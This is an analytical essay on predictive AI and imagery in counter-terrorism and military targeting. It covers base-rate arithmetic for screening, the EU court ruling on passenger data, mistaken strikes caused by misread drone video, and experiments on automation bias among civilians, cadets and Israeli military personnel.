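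Deeks developed the idea into a 2025 book, which Patel (2025) reviews in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*. Deeks describes how the problem spreads to the people who are supposed to oversee secret work. Members of Congress may not know that analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report, or that an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses and require the government to report them to Congress. Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal institute, supports more reporting but doubts that existing reporting models will fit. Rules on covert action assume a separate event that someone can report, whereas a targeting or surveillance system may run continuously.

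Deeks also wants the military to explain in public why it uses predictive tools, how it tests them and how it trains people to avoid automation bias. She argues that the secrecy around US detention and interrogation after 2001 made the eventual criticism harsher, and that officials later eased some of that criticism by publishing their legal reasoning without revealing operations. Patel doubts that agencies will disclose much voluntarily. But she points out that Congress has already made the government review secret surveillance rulings for release, and that the redacted versions have shown the public how some programmes work.

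It is unclear how opacity affects an officer who receives a recommendation. Deeks expects soldiers to defer to software more than judges do, because they have less time and are probably more comfortable with technology. She also suggests that officers may distrust a recommendation they can't explain. Both reactions are plausible, but in 2018 she was predicting them rather than reporting results.

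### A hundred plotters among ten million

Suppose a tool screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. It flags 99% of the plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The tool therefore flags 99 plotters, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or 99,999 innocent people. Only 99 of its 100,098 flags are right, or about one in a thousand.

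The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = s·b / [s·b + (1 − t)(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. When b is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on t. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch one more plotter, while raising the specificity to 99.9% would avoid wrongly flagging about 90,000 innocent people.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Plotters flagged (of 100) | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
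|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 50% | 99.992% | 50 | 800 | 1 in 17 |
| 99% | 99.999% | 99 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

The third row uses the rates reported for SKYNET. They look good by comparison, but the tool reached its false-positive rate of 0.008% only by missing half of the couriers it was meant to find. McKendrick estimates that even this rate would mean about 15,000 people wrongly identified, assuming the tool screened Pakistan's whole population of nearly 200 million. For the 55 million phones in the data, it would mean about 4,400 false positives.

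Crude profiles are far worse at identifying terrorists. McKendrick calculates from British figures that a male convert to Islam has less than a 0.03% chance of being convicted of terrorism, although converts are over-represented among those convicted. An agency that watched male converts would intrude on thousands of harmless men and still miss most terrorists, because more than 90% of those convicted are not male converts.

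Better AI could improve these rates, particularly by reading messages instead of counting calls, but it would still have few past attacks to learn from. ICCT notes that prediction works best for common offences such as burglary, and that terrorist acts are rare and tend to differ from one another.

### The case for prediction

McKendrick knows these numbers and still defends prediction. In her paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, she starts from the fact that states already try to prevent attacks and so already predict them. Without good predictions, they have to spread searches and surveillance widely or rely on hunches. With a tool that directed attention to the right people, they could use scarce staff better and leave most of the population alone. Software that scanned everyone's data and immediately deleted what it didn't need might also be less intrusive than storing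 the data for years for analysts to search.

The arithmetic partly supports McKendrick. A flag raises the chance that someone is a plotter from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and investigators can find 99 of the 100 plotters by looking at 1% of the population. Checking each flagged person's file for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. That is a reasonable amount of work to find 99 people who plan to kill. But no agency could put 100,000 people under surveillance, and detaining them would be indefensible. She accepts this distinction, and holds that the output should only prompt a person to look more closely and never count as proof.

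Prediction works much better in a smaller group. Suppose the same tool screens 20,000 people already known to the police, and all 100 plotters are among them. It flags 99 plotters and 199 others, so one flag in three is right. McKendrick notes that an experimental algorithm in Britain had flagged the man who bombed Manchester in 2017 as worth a closer look before he attacked. One success doesn't show how many harmless people the algorithm also flagged, but it suggests that such tools can find people whom investigators have overlooked.

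However, this is a problem for part of McKendrick's case. She is most interested in scanning large parts of the population for unknown threats, where the base rate is lowest. She wants this to supplement the traditional method of working outwards from known suspects, where the arithmetic is more favourable.

As a safeguard, McKendrick proposes that an agency should have to show that a model works before using it, and abandon it if it doesn't. This is sensible, but missing feedback makes it hard to do. If an agency has records of only ten past plotters and a model finds five of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Those ten were also either caught or carried out attacks, so they may not resemble plotters who are still hidden. False positives are easier to estimate, because the agency can run the model on a large sample of ordinary people and assume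 that nearly all of them are harmless.

### What a reviewer can add

Agencies usually respond to concerns about false positives by promising that a person will check each flag. How much this helps depends on what that person can see. A reviewer who sees only the flag knows that about one in a thousand is right, but can't tell which. Clearing nine flags in ten at random would clear about 90,000 innocent people and about 89 of the 99 plotters. About one in a thousand of the people still flagged would be a plotter, as before.

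A reviewer with new evidence can do much better. The passport may show a different date of birth from the watch-list entry, or a phone call may explain the odd route. If this second check is as accurate as the tool and its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, it would leave 98 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so about one in 11 of those still flagged would be a plotter. The improvement depends entirely on the new information, because a reviewer who only rereads the tool's data is likely to find the same innocent people suspicious.

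Even a well-informed reviewer has to stay alert through about a thousand harmless cases for every real one. Students in the flight simulator missed errors that were far more common than that. The danger may be the opposite of automation bias, because someone who has cleared 900 flags in a row may clear the next one without reading it.

### The EU ruling on passenger data

In 2022 the EU's highest court had to decide how much human review and explanation passenger screening requires. A human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU directive on passenger data. *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a record kept by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), shows that the judges described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance and found the directive valid only if governments interpret it narrowly. For instance, governments may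 not keep every passenger's data for five years, and they may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. The court reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a hit. The human check would then be pointless, and the traveller could not effectively challenge the result in court, for example as discriminatory.

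The scope of this ban is open to debate, according to the legal analysis site Verfassungsblog (2023). A model that learns from past data and then stays fixed does not change its own criteria, so it seems to fall outside the wording. But if nobody can explain its hits, the court's reasons for the ban apply just as strongly, and a traveller could use them to challenge a government that relied on the wording.

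The judges accepted that automated screening has a "fairly substantial" margin of error and required substantive human review. The passenger unit must have clear, objective criteria for reviewing hits and must keep records of each review. It may pass on a hit only if the review finds something that could support a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion where appropriate. A reviewer who sees only a flag could not meet these requirements.

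Travellers also get some information, although less than a defendant would. The authorities must ensure that travellers can understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court, but need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The traveller must be able to examine them too, except where state security is under threat, which could be an important exception in terrorism cases.

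The ruling therefore removes only some kinds of opacity. It limits model complexity, requires a record of the reasons and lets a judge see what is kept secret. It also requires governments to review their criteria regularly to reduce false positives. But it gives them no way to know how many plotters the criteria miss, and it doesn't apply to American watch-lists or to targeting in war.

### Flagging visa holders in the United States

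US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tried to buy machine-learning software that would search the internet to help vet visa applicants. McKendrick reports that the agency gave up in 2018, when it became clear that no such product was ready to buy.

In March 2025 the news outlet Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the US lists as terrorist. The software's contribution is much less clear. In a federal trial in Boston that July, a senior immigration official testified that analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website run by anonymous activists. The testimony shows that officials looked for people to investigate because of their activism, but in this instance the names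 came mainly from a list compiled by people.

American disclosure rules leave large gaps. Patel explains that a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to make yearly inventories of national-security AI systems with a high impact on rights or safety, but did not provide for publishing them. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, does publish information about some of its other AI systems. Whether the public hears about a tool can therefore depend on whether officials classify it as a national-security system.

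"Supporter" is an even vaguer label than "terrorist". A student might share a Hamas statement to praise it, condemn it or discuss it in a seminar, and software or a hurried official could confuse these purposes. If an official cancels a visa because a post was flagged as supporting terrorism, no later event will show whether the flag was right, whereas people might notice if a prediction that someone will attack turns out to be wrong.

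## How do drone images mislead those who decide on strikes?

A commander deciding on a strike often has little more than live video from above, and may have only minutes to judge whether the people on the screen are fighters. By contrast, an official who doubts a flag on an airline passenger can phone the traveller or compare dates of birth. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) examines four strikes in which US or Israeli forces killed civilians by mistake. In all four, the military at least partly blamed misread aerial images or failed equipment.

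As far as the inquiries disclosed, no software recommended the target in any of these cases. The cases are still relevant to predictive tools, because a person checking a recommended target may well have to use the same kind of video.

### What a picture from the air leaves out

A drone camera captures less detail when it covers more ground. Suppose the picture is 1,280 pixels wide, the minimum that researchers at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set for drones that help fight aircraft fires. If it shows a strip of ground 400 metres wide, each pixel covers about 31 centimetres. A metre-long rocket launcher and a metre-long log would both be about three pixels long and less than one pixel wide. Zooming in to a width of 100 metres makes them about 13 pixels long, but the operator sees only a sixteenth of the area. Military cameras have different resolutions but the same trade-off.

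At night, crews often rely on infrared sensors, which pick up heat but not colour. These can show people in a courtyard, but not the red cross on a roof. Many feeds also have no sound.

For a 2021 New York Times investigation, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Azmat Khan analysed 1,311 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military's footage often missed people inside buildings, under trees or under the covers that shade cars and market stalls. Sometimes the military had only a few seconds of video from before a strike. In the Iraqi city of Ramadi in 2015, US forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and struck the building. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike.

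The picture can also be out of date by the time the weapon lands. In more than half of the cases where the military accepted it had probably killed civilians, one or two people died because they entered the target area after the crew had fired. Khan thinks a wider view or a second drone could have prevented many of these deaths.

In the chat messages that accompany a strike, crews label a building with its "slant", the number of men, women and children they have seen there. Four men, one woman and three children would be 4/1/3. An officer who reads only the message can't tell whether 4/0/0 means that there are no women or children in the building or that they are indoors and nobody has seen them.

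How reassuring it is to see no civilians depends on how likely the video was to show them:

chance that civilians are present when none are visible = c(1 − v) / [c(1 − v) + (1 − c)]

If analysts estimate a 30% chance that civilians are present before watching the video, and the video would have a 90% chance of showing any who were there, seeing nobody lowers the estimate to about 4%. If the video would have only a 20% chance of showing them, because families are asleep indoors, the estimate falls only to about 26%. Khan describes strikes in which the military had detected "no civilian presence" while families were sleeping through the day during the Ramadan fast.

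### How expectation fills the gaps

On 4 January 2009, during a three-week Israeli offensive in Gaza, soldiers ordered members of the Al-Samouni family to take refuge in one relative's house. About 100 people gathered there, mostly women and children. The next morning five men went outside to collect firewood to make bread. Officers in an Israeli war room saw a grainy drone image of five men holding long, cylindrical objects and took them for rocket-propelled grenades. The first projectile killed two of the men. Two or three more hit the house within five minutes and killed another 19 people.

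The Israeli military investigated and concluded that officers had misread the image, but did not examine why. Krebs suggests availability bias, because Palestinian fighters had used such rockets in the preceding days and officers could easily have thought of rockets first. This explanation is plausible but untested. Officers could reasonably consider rockets more likely after the recent attacks, but they were wrong to act on an image that could equally have shown firewood.

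The first interpretation can then anchor later ones. Once officers believe that five men have rockets, the house behind them looks like a fighters' position, and the officers may start with too low an estimate of the number of civilians inside. The army had information that suggested otherwise, since its own ground troops had sent the family there. It is unclear from the investigation whether anyone in the war room considered this.

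Expectation also seems to have shaped an attack on a beach in Gaza on 16 July 2014. Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would meet at a compound in the harbour, where Israel had struck a container the day before. Drone operators saw several figures run towards the container and identified them as Hamas fighters. The first missile killed one, and the others fled. A second missile killed three more on the public beach. The four dead were boys from the Bakr family, aged 10 and 11, and the attack injured four other children.

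A naval intelligence officer later said that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling" the figures were adults. The only visual sign Israel mentioned in its legal response was that they moved "swiftly", as children on a beach often do. The forces also believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept civilians out of the compound, but did not use the video to check. After the first missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they were worried about civilians on the beach. Apparently nobody answered before the second missile.

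### Eight hours of video in Kabul

More footage doesn't necessarily correct a wrong first impression. On 26 August 2021 a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and almost 200 Afghans. Intelligence then suggested that ISIS-K, the regional branch of Islamic State, would attack again with a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. On 29 August drone operators spotted a white Corolla at what they believed was an ISIS-K compound, and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

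The table draws on Krebs and on Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

| What analysts saw | What they took it for | The ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla | The car in the intelligence reports | One of the most common cars in Afghanistan |
| Ahmadi receiving a bag | A match with the airport attack | A laptop bag from his boss |
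| Men carefully loading containers | Explosives | Water for a home with an unreliable supply |
| A winding route with many stops | A bomber avoiding cameras | A working day, with a stop at his employer's office |
| Someone closing a gate behind the car | A staging point for the attack | Ahmadi arriving home |

The analysts had five signs that fitted an attack, but a sign is evidence only if a bomber is more likely to produce it than an ordinary driver:

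odds after the signs = odds before × R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is how many times more likely that sign is if the driver is a bomber than if he isn't. If analysts treat each of the five signs as three times more likely for a bomber, and as independent of the others, together they multiply the odds by 243. If ordinary drivers do these things just as often, every R is 1 and eight hours of watching should not change the odds. The tip did make a white Corolla more suspicious than another car, but the city had many of them. The analysts also judged each later sign in light of the first, so the signs weren't independent.

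Other information made little difference. According to an interview in the military's investigation, a report that arrived after commanders had approved the strike indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day. The threat was then no longer immediate, but the team didn't want to lose sight of the car. Children were visible in the courtyard two minutes before launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the Air Force's review, said they were easy to miss unless someone was looking for them, but looking for them was part of the job. He blamed "execution errors", communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, and see, evidence that supports what one already believes.

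### Two buildings in Kunduz

A crewed gunship, not a drone, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. The aircraft was supporting US and Afghan ground forces, and its intended target was a building held by the Taliban. It had taken off in a hurry, before its systems had the full list of protected sites, which included the hospital. The crew then thought they were under threat and circled farther away than planned, which made the targeting system less precise. When they entered the target's coordinates, the camera pointed at an empty field.

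The crew looked for a large building and found one about 300 metres to the south, which was the hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. The navigator questioned the distance, so the sensor operator entered the coordinates again. This time the camera pointed at the right building, which the operator thought looked like a prison. Unsure which of the two to attack, the crew asked for a description. The ground force told them to look for an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. They saw a covered gate at the hospital, discussed whether it counted as arched, and chose the hospital. Their infrared sensors couldn't show the colours of the MSF flag.

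The aircrew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* records that MSF began alerting US officials at about 2:19, but the attack continued until about 2:38. MSF counted 42 dead. The investigation found that human errors, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment, caused the strike.

### Looking only at the screen

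Krebs argues that video is so vivid that it draws attention away from everything else. The best-known test of this is *Seeing is believing* (McGuirl, Sarter and Woods, 2008), followed in 2009 by a journal article, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*. Eight incident commanders, who direct emergency responses, handled a simulated fire at a petrochemical plant. They had a live feed like one from a drone and more traditional sources such as spoken and written messages. The other sources reported important changes that the video did not show.

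Nearly all eight commanders missed these changes. They also searched for less information, rarely cross-checked sources and considered fewer explanations. McGuirl and colleagues conclude that the commanders trusted the video too much. But the study was small and all eight had the video, so we can't tell how many would have missed the changes without it.

Krebs also cites an experiment by Oron-Gilad and Parmet, in which soldiers on patrol who had a video feed from an unmanned vehicle ahead of them were slower to get their bearings and respond to threats than soldiers without one. The FAA, however, flew drones over live fire exercises and found, partly from feedback collected during the tests, that the video gave commanders a significantly better picture of the situation. These results are compatible, because video could help people understand what it shows while making them more likely to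 miss other things.

### Misreading or automation bias?

Krebs counts excessive trust in aerial images as automation bias, which fits some of the evidence better than the rest. In the Al-Samouni case people, not the camera, judged whether the objects were rockets. Their mistake was therefore a misreading rather than an error of commission, which requires wrong advice from a machine. The beach attack is closer to an error of omission, because the forces treated a picture with no recognisable children as evidence that no children were there. The commanders in the fire simulation made a similar mistake when they treated the video as complete.

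In Kunduz, the system pointed to the correct building the second time the crew entered the coordinates, but they relied on a vague verbal description instead. Their doubts about the system were understandable, because it had just pointed them to an empty field. In experiments, people similarly lost confidence in a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes.

These cases therefore can't show how often people defer to predictive tools, but they do show that watching video can be a weak check on an existing suspicion. The tip about a white Corolla worked much as a flag from a predictive tool would, and eight hours of video only made the analysts more confident in it. A shorter look at a target recommended by software could easily have the same effect, though people may weigh a tip from software differently from one from intelligence officers. Software might also have helped in Kabul, where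 two children were visible in the footage nine seconds before launch. A program that marked them on the screen could have caught what the analysts missed, if it worked on poor video and someone could still stop the strike.

### The strikes that nobody counts

Aerial images give militaries essential information about targets and nearby civilians, and Krebs does not argue that militaries would decide better without them. Crews can call off an attack if they see someone walk into the area. An attack called off this way kills nobody and rarely leads to a public inquiry. Krebs also chose her cases from those in which a military had acknowledged a problem with images and released details. She says that errors are a selective sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how often images mislead.

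Drone video can also leave civilian deaths uncounted. US forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. Of the 1,311 assessments that Khan obtained for Iraq and Syria, the military judged civilian casualties probable in 216. It often dismissed the others because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too brief to tell. Investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. If video fails to show a family before a strike and their bodies afterwards, the military will record the strike as a success.

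This nearly happened in Kabul. Officials said large secondary explosions showed the car had been carrying explosives, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". The military later concluded that the missile had probably ignited a gas tank. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that within three hours, analysts believed three children had died. The military acknowledged its mistake only after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. Journalists can't do this for most strikes in remote areas.

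### What happened to those responsible

None of the four strikes led to criminal charges. In the Al-Samouni case, the explanation that officers had misread an image also changed the mind of Richard Goldstone, the South African judge who led the UN inquiry into the Gaza offensive. The inquiry's 2009 report concluded that the attack on the house was a deliberate strike on civilians and might be a crime against humanity. In 2011, after Israel disclosed the error, Goldstone wrote in The Washington Post that the shelling was "apparently the consequence of an Israeli commander's erroneous interpretation of a drone image". Israeli authorities used the article as proof that the whole report was false and biased.

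In her earlier article on predictive technologies, Krebs writes that the suggestion of a technological error was enough for Goldstone to find the Israeli decision-makers blameless. The sentence quoted above doesn't go that far. A misread image is a good reason to doubt that the commander meant to kill civilians, but the misreading could still have been careless, and the Israeli investigation was still under way. In 2012 military prosecutors announced that they had found neither intent nor criminal negligence and would take no legal action.

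Israel's military closed the beach case in 2015, and the High Court of Justice rejected the families' petition in 2022 after seeing confidential intelligence without the families present. The attorney general's office had accepted that anyone on the ground could easily see that the figures were children. But it held that the attack's legality depends on what the person who approved it could see, which was the drone video.

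Krebs replies that the choice to use video was itself part of the decision. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. On the beach, the forces became suspicious because of the video, then used the same video as their main precaution against acting on that suspicion wrongly. Israel argued that its forces could not have identified the figures as children from that video. If so, the video was almost useless for checking that no children were there, and the state never explained why the forces relied on it. This is Krebs's strongest argument, because it holds whatever biases the operators had. She also argues that the law is vague about how certain an attacker must be, and that images can make people more certain without making them more accurate.

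The Kunduz attack had the most serious consequences for the service members involved. The investigation identified 16 of them for possible discipline, and measures included removal from command and letters of reprimand. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict, but had not committed a war crime because the violation was unintentional. Senior officers cited the equipment failures as a mitigating factor. In MSF's *Kunduz*, the organisation's president called it "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack, and MSF asked for an independent investigation.

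Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reported that Said found no violation of the law in the Kabul strike and recommended no disciplinary action. The defence secretary later decided not to punish anyone. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, Krebs proposes holding the organisation, rather than individuals, accountable for technology-related failures, so that people can admit errors without fear of retaliation. That would suit the Kabul case, where several teams contributed to the failure. CIA analysts reportedly saw signs of children before the launch, but they were in a different place from the strike team, and the warning did not arrive in time.

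## What do experiments on military decisions show?

Unlike inquiries into mistaken strikes, experiments can measure how often military staff follow bad advice, because the experimenters decide when the advice is wrong. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, people playing a drone operator reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them. In another, Israeli military personnel were more reluctant to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers count errors, and part probably from how sure people were of their own answers.

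### Friend or enemy

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), involved about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether pictured aeroplanes belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most test rounds, after answering, they received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They made the advice right only about half the time.

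People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores switched in 20% of rounds when the advice came from an AI. The rate rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In this explanation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to trust it.

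The switching rates alone can't support all of these conclusions. Horowitz and Kahn call the most knowledgeable people well balanced and the least knowledgeable averse, even though the most knowledgeable switched less. To tell balance from aversion, we need to know whether the switches helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, nearly 70% of the switches that followed an AI's advice corrected a mistake if the person had a lot of background in AI, compared with around half if the person had little. That is better evidence that knowledge helps, but the sample included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

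People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers may respond differently from the public, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

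The error analysis covered only AI advice given in the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. The results are easy to misread because the percentages have different denominators.

| | Cadets | Civilians | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong |
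| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (870 for both groups together) |
| Did not switch to a right answer on the AI's advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong |

The adjustment roughly doubles the error rates, almost entirely because it changes the denominator. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so the cadets made 20 errors in roughly 258 chances, or about 8%, and the civilians made 143 in roughly 796, or 18%. These higher rates better show how often wrong advice misled people.

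The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The exact rates are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups.

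The cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds on the AI's advice and 6.1% on the human analyst's. For the civilians, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so most of the switching looks like a general readiness to take advice rather than automation bias.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in warfighting and AI probably made them less prone to automation bias, but accept that they can't prove this. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more cautious about it. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

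But neither a person's background in AI nor their attitudes to it predicted whether they followed wrong advice, once the statistical model accounted for their group. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, we would expect those who knew the most to make the fewest errors. General military training could still matter, since all the cadets had it, but the study can't separate its effect from those of other differences between cadets and civilians.

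The cadets were better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, against 52% for the civilians. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than chance, even though the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. Many of the civilians were probably guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, and has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. A cadet who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has good reason to reject the same advice. So the study may largely compare people who could do the task with people who couldn't, or who weren't trying very hard.

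Kahn and colleagues included practice scores in their model, and these did not predict errors either. However, five questions with two possible answers each are a poor measure of skill. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The civilians' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, so most of the differences between them could have been luck. Adjusting for such a noisy measure can't remove the effect of skill.

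Timing also complicates the comparison between civilians and cadets, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is convincing, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may have changed in those three years. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy.

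Testing the same cadets before and after their training, alongside others who hadn't yet had it, would give a clearer answer. Even then, the result might not apply to most soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### When keeping an answer looks like aversion

Kahn and colleagues count a round as algorithm aversion if the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer. The figures don't seem to support their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

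The 45% figure for rejected good advice seems to include many rounds in which people had already given the right answer. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the figure would otherwise mean that people rejected about 90% of its correct advice, which is hard to believe. If the cadets did as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, they started with the right answer 77% of the time. When the AI then agreed with them, they had no reason to change their answer, but the count apparently treats an unchanged answer as a rejection.

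By a rough estimate, the cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI was right. They switched to the right answer in about 29 of those rounds and kept a wrong answer in the other 30. They would therefore have rejected correct advice in about half the rounds where they needed it, rather than in 90%. The estimate is rough because the published totals don't include how many first answers were right.

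People may also keep a wrong answer because they feel sure of it, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from distrust of the AI. Rejecting the AI's advice wasn't really algorithm aversion, because the advice was less accurate than the cadets' own judgement. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have been right about 77% of the time, and one who followed every recommendation about 50%, though the cadets had no way of knowing this.

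### A robot that guessed

People deferred to the AI far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told participants that they were flying a drone over 12 places and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

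At each place, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Each photograph had a symbol meaning "enemy" or "civilian". Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. When it introduced itself, the robot said it could process images but might make mistakes. Its opinions were actually random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

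The first experiment involved 135 students, and the second involved 423 American adults recruited online. None of them were there as military experts.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
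| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The falls in accuracy of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to the rounds in which the robot disagreed with people. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Over all 12 rounds, the robot therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points.

These reversal rates are much higher than the cadets' 3.9%, partly because the denominators differ again. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds with a disagreement, while the switching rates from the aircraft studies include rounds in which the adviser agreed. Random advice on a question with two answers differs from a person's own answer half the time, however skilled the person is, so the 23% switching rate in the nine-country survey is equivalent to about 46% of disagreements. Holbrook's participants still reversed their decisions more often, but the gap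 is much smaller than in the raw rates.

Uncertainty probably explains much of what remains. The students who changed their identification had been 49% confident in it, while those who kept it had been 66% confident. The online adults showed almost the same pattern. Participants also could not check their answer, because the photograph no longer showed the symbol, whereas people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the wings with the guide. The robot's appearance made little difference. A lifelike robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen, and a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box still changed people's minds 65% of the time.

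Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have realised that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That would have been difficult, because nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right, and a good adviser would also have disagreed with them quite often. If a student is right 72% of the time and an adviser 90%, they will disagree in about 4 rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in 6, a difference that would be hard to notice. Participants gave the robot more weight than it deserved, but it is less clear that this was unreasonable given the information they had. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people deferred because the adviser was a machine.

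People were less willing to change their answer after first identifying the target as civilian than after identifying it as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm someone may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. They also say that their task bears no resemblance to how militaries identify threats, and that future studies should test people with relevant expertise.

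### Military personnel and targeting software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes much closer to real military targeting. They built a replica of a decision support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

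Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an automated system. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

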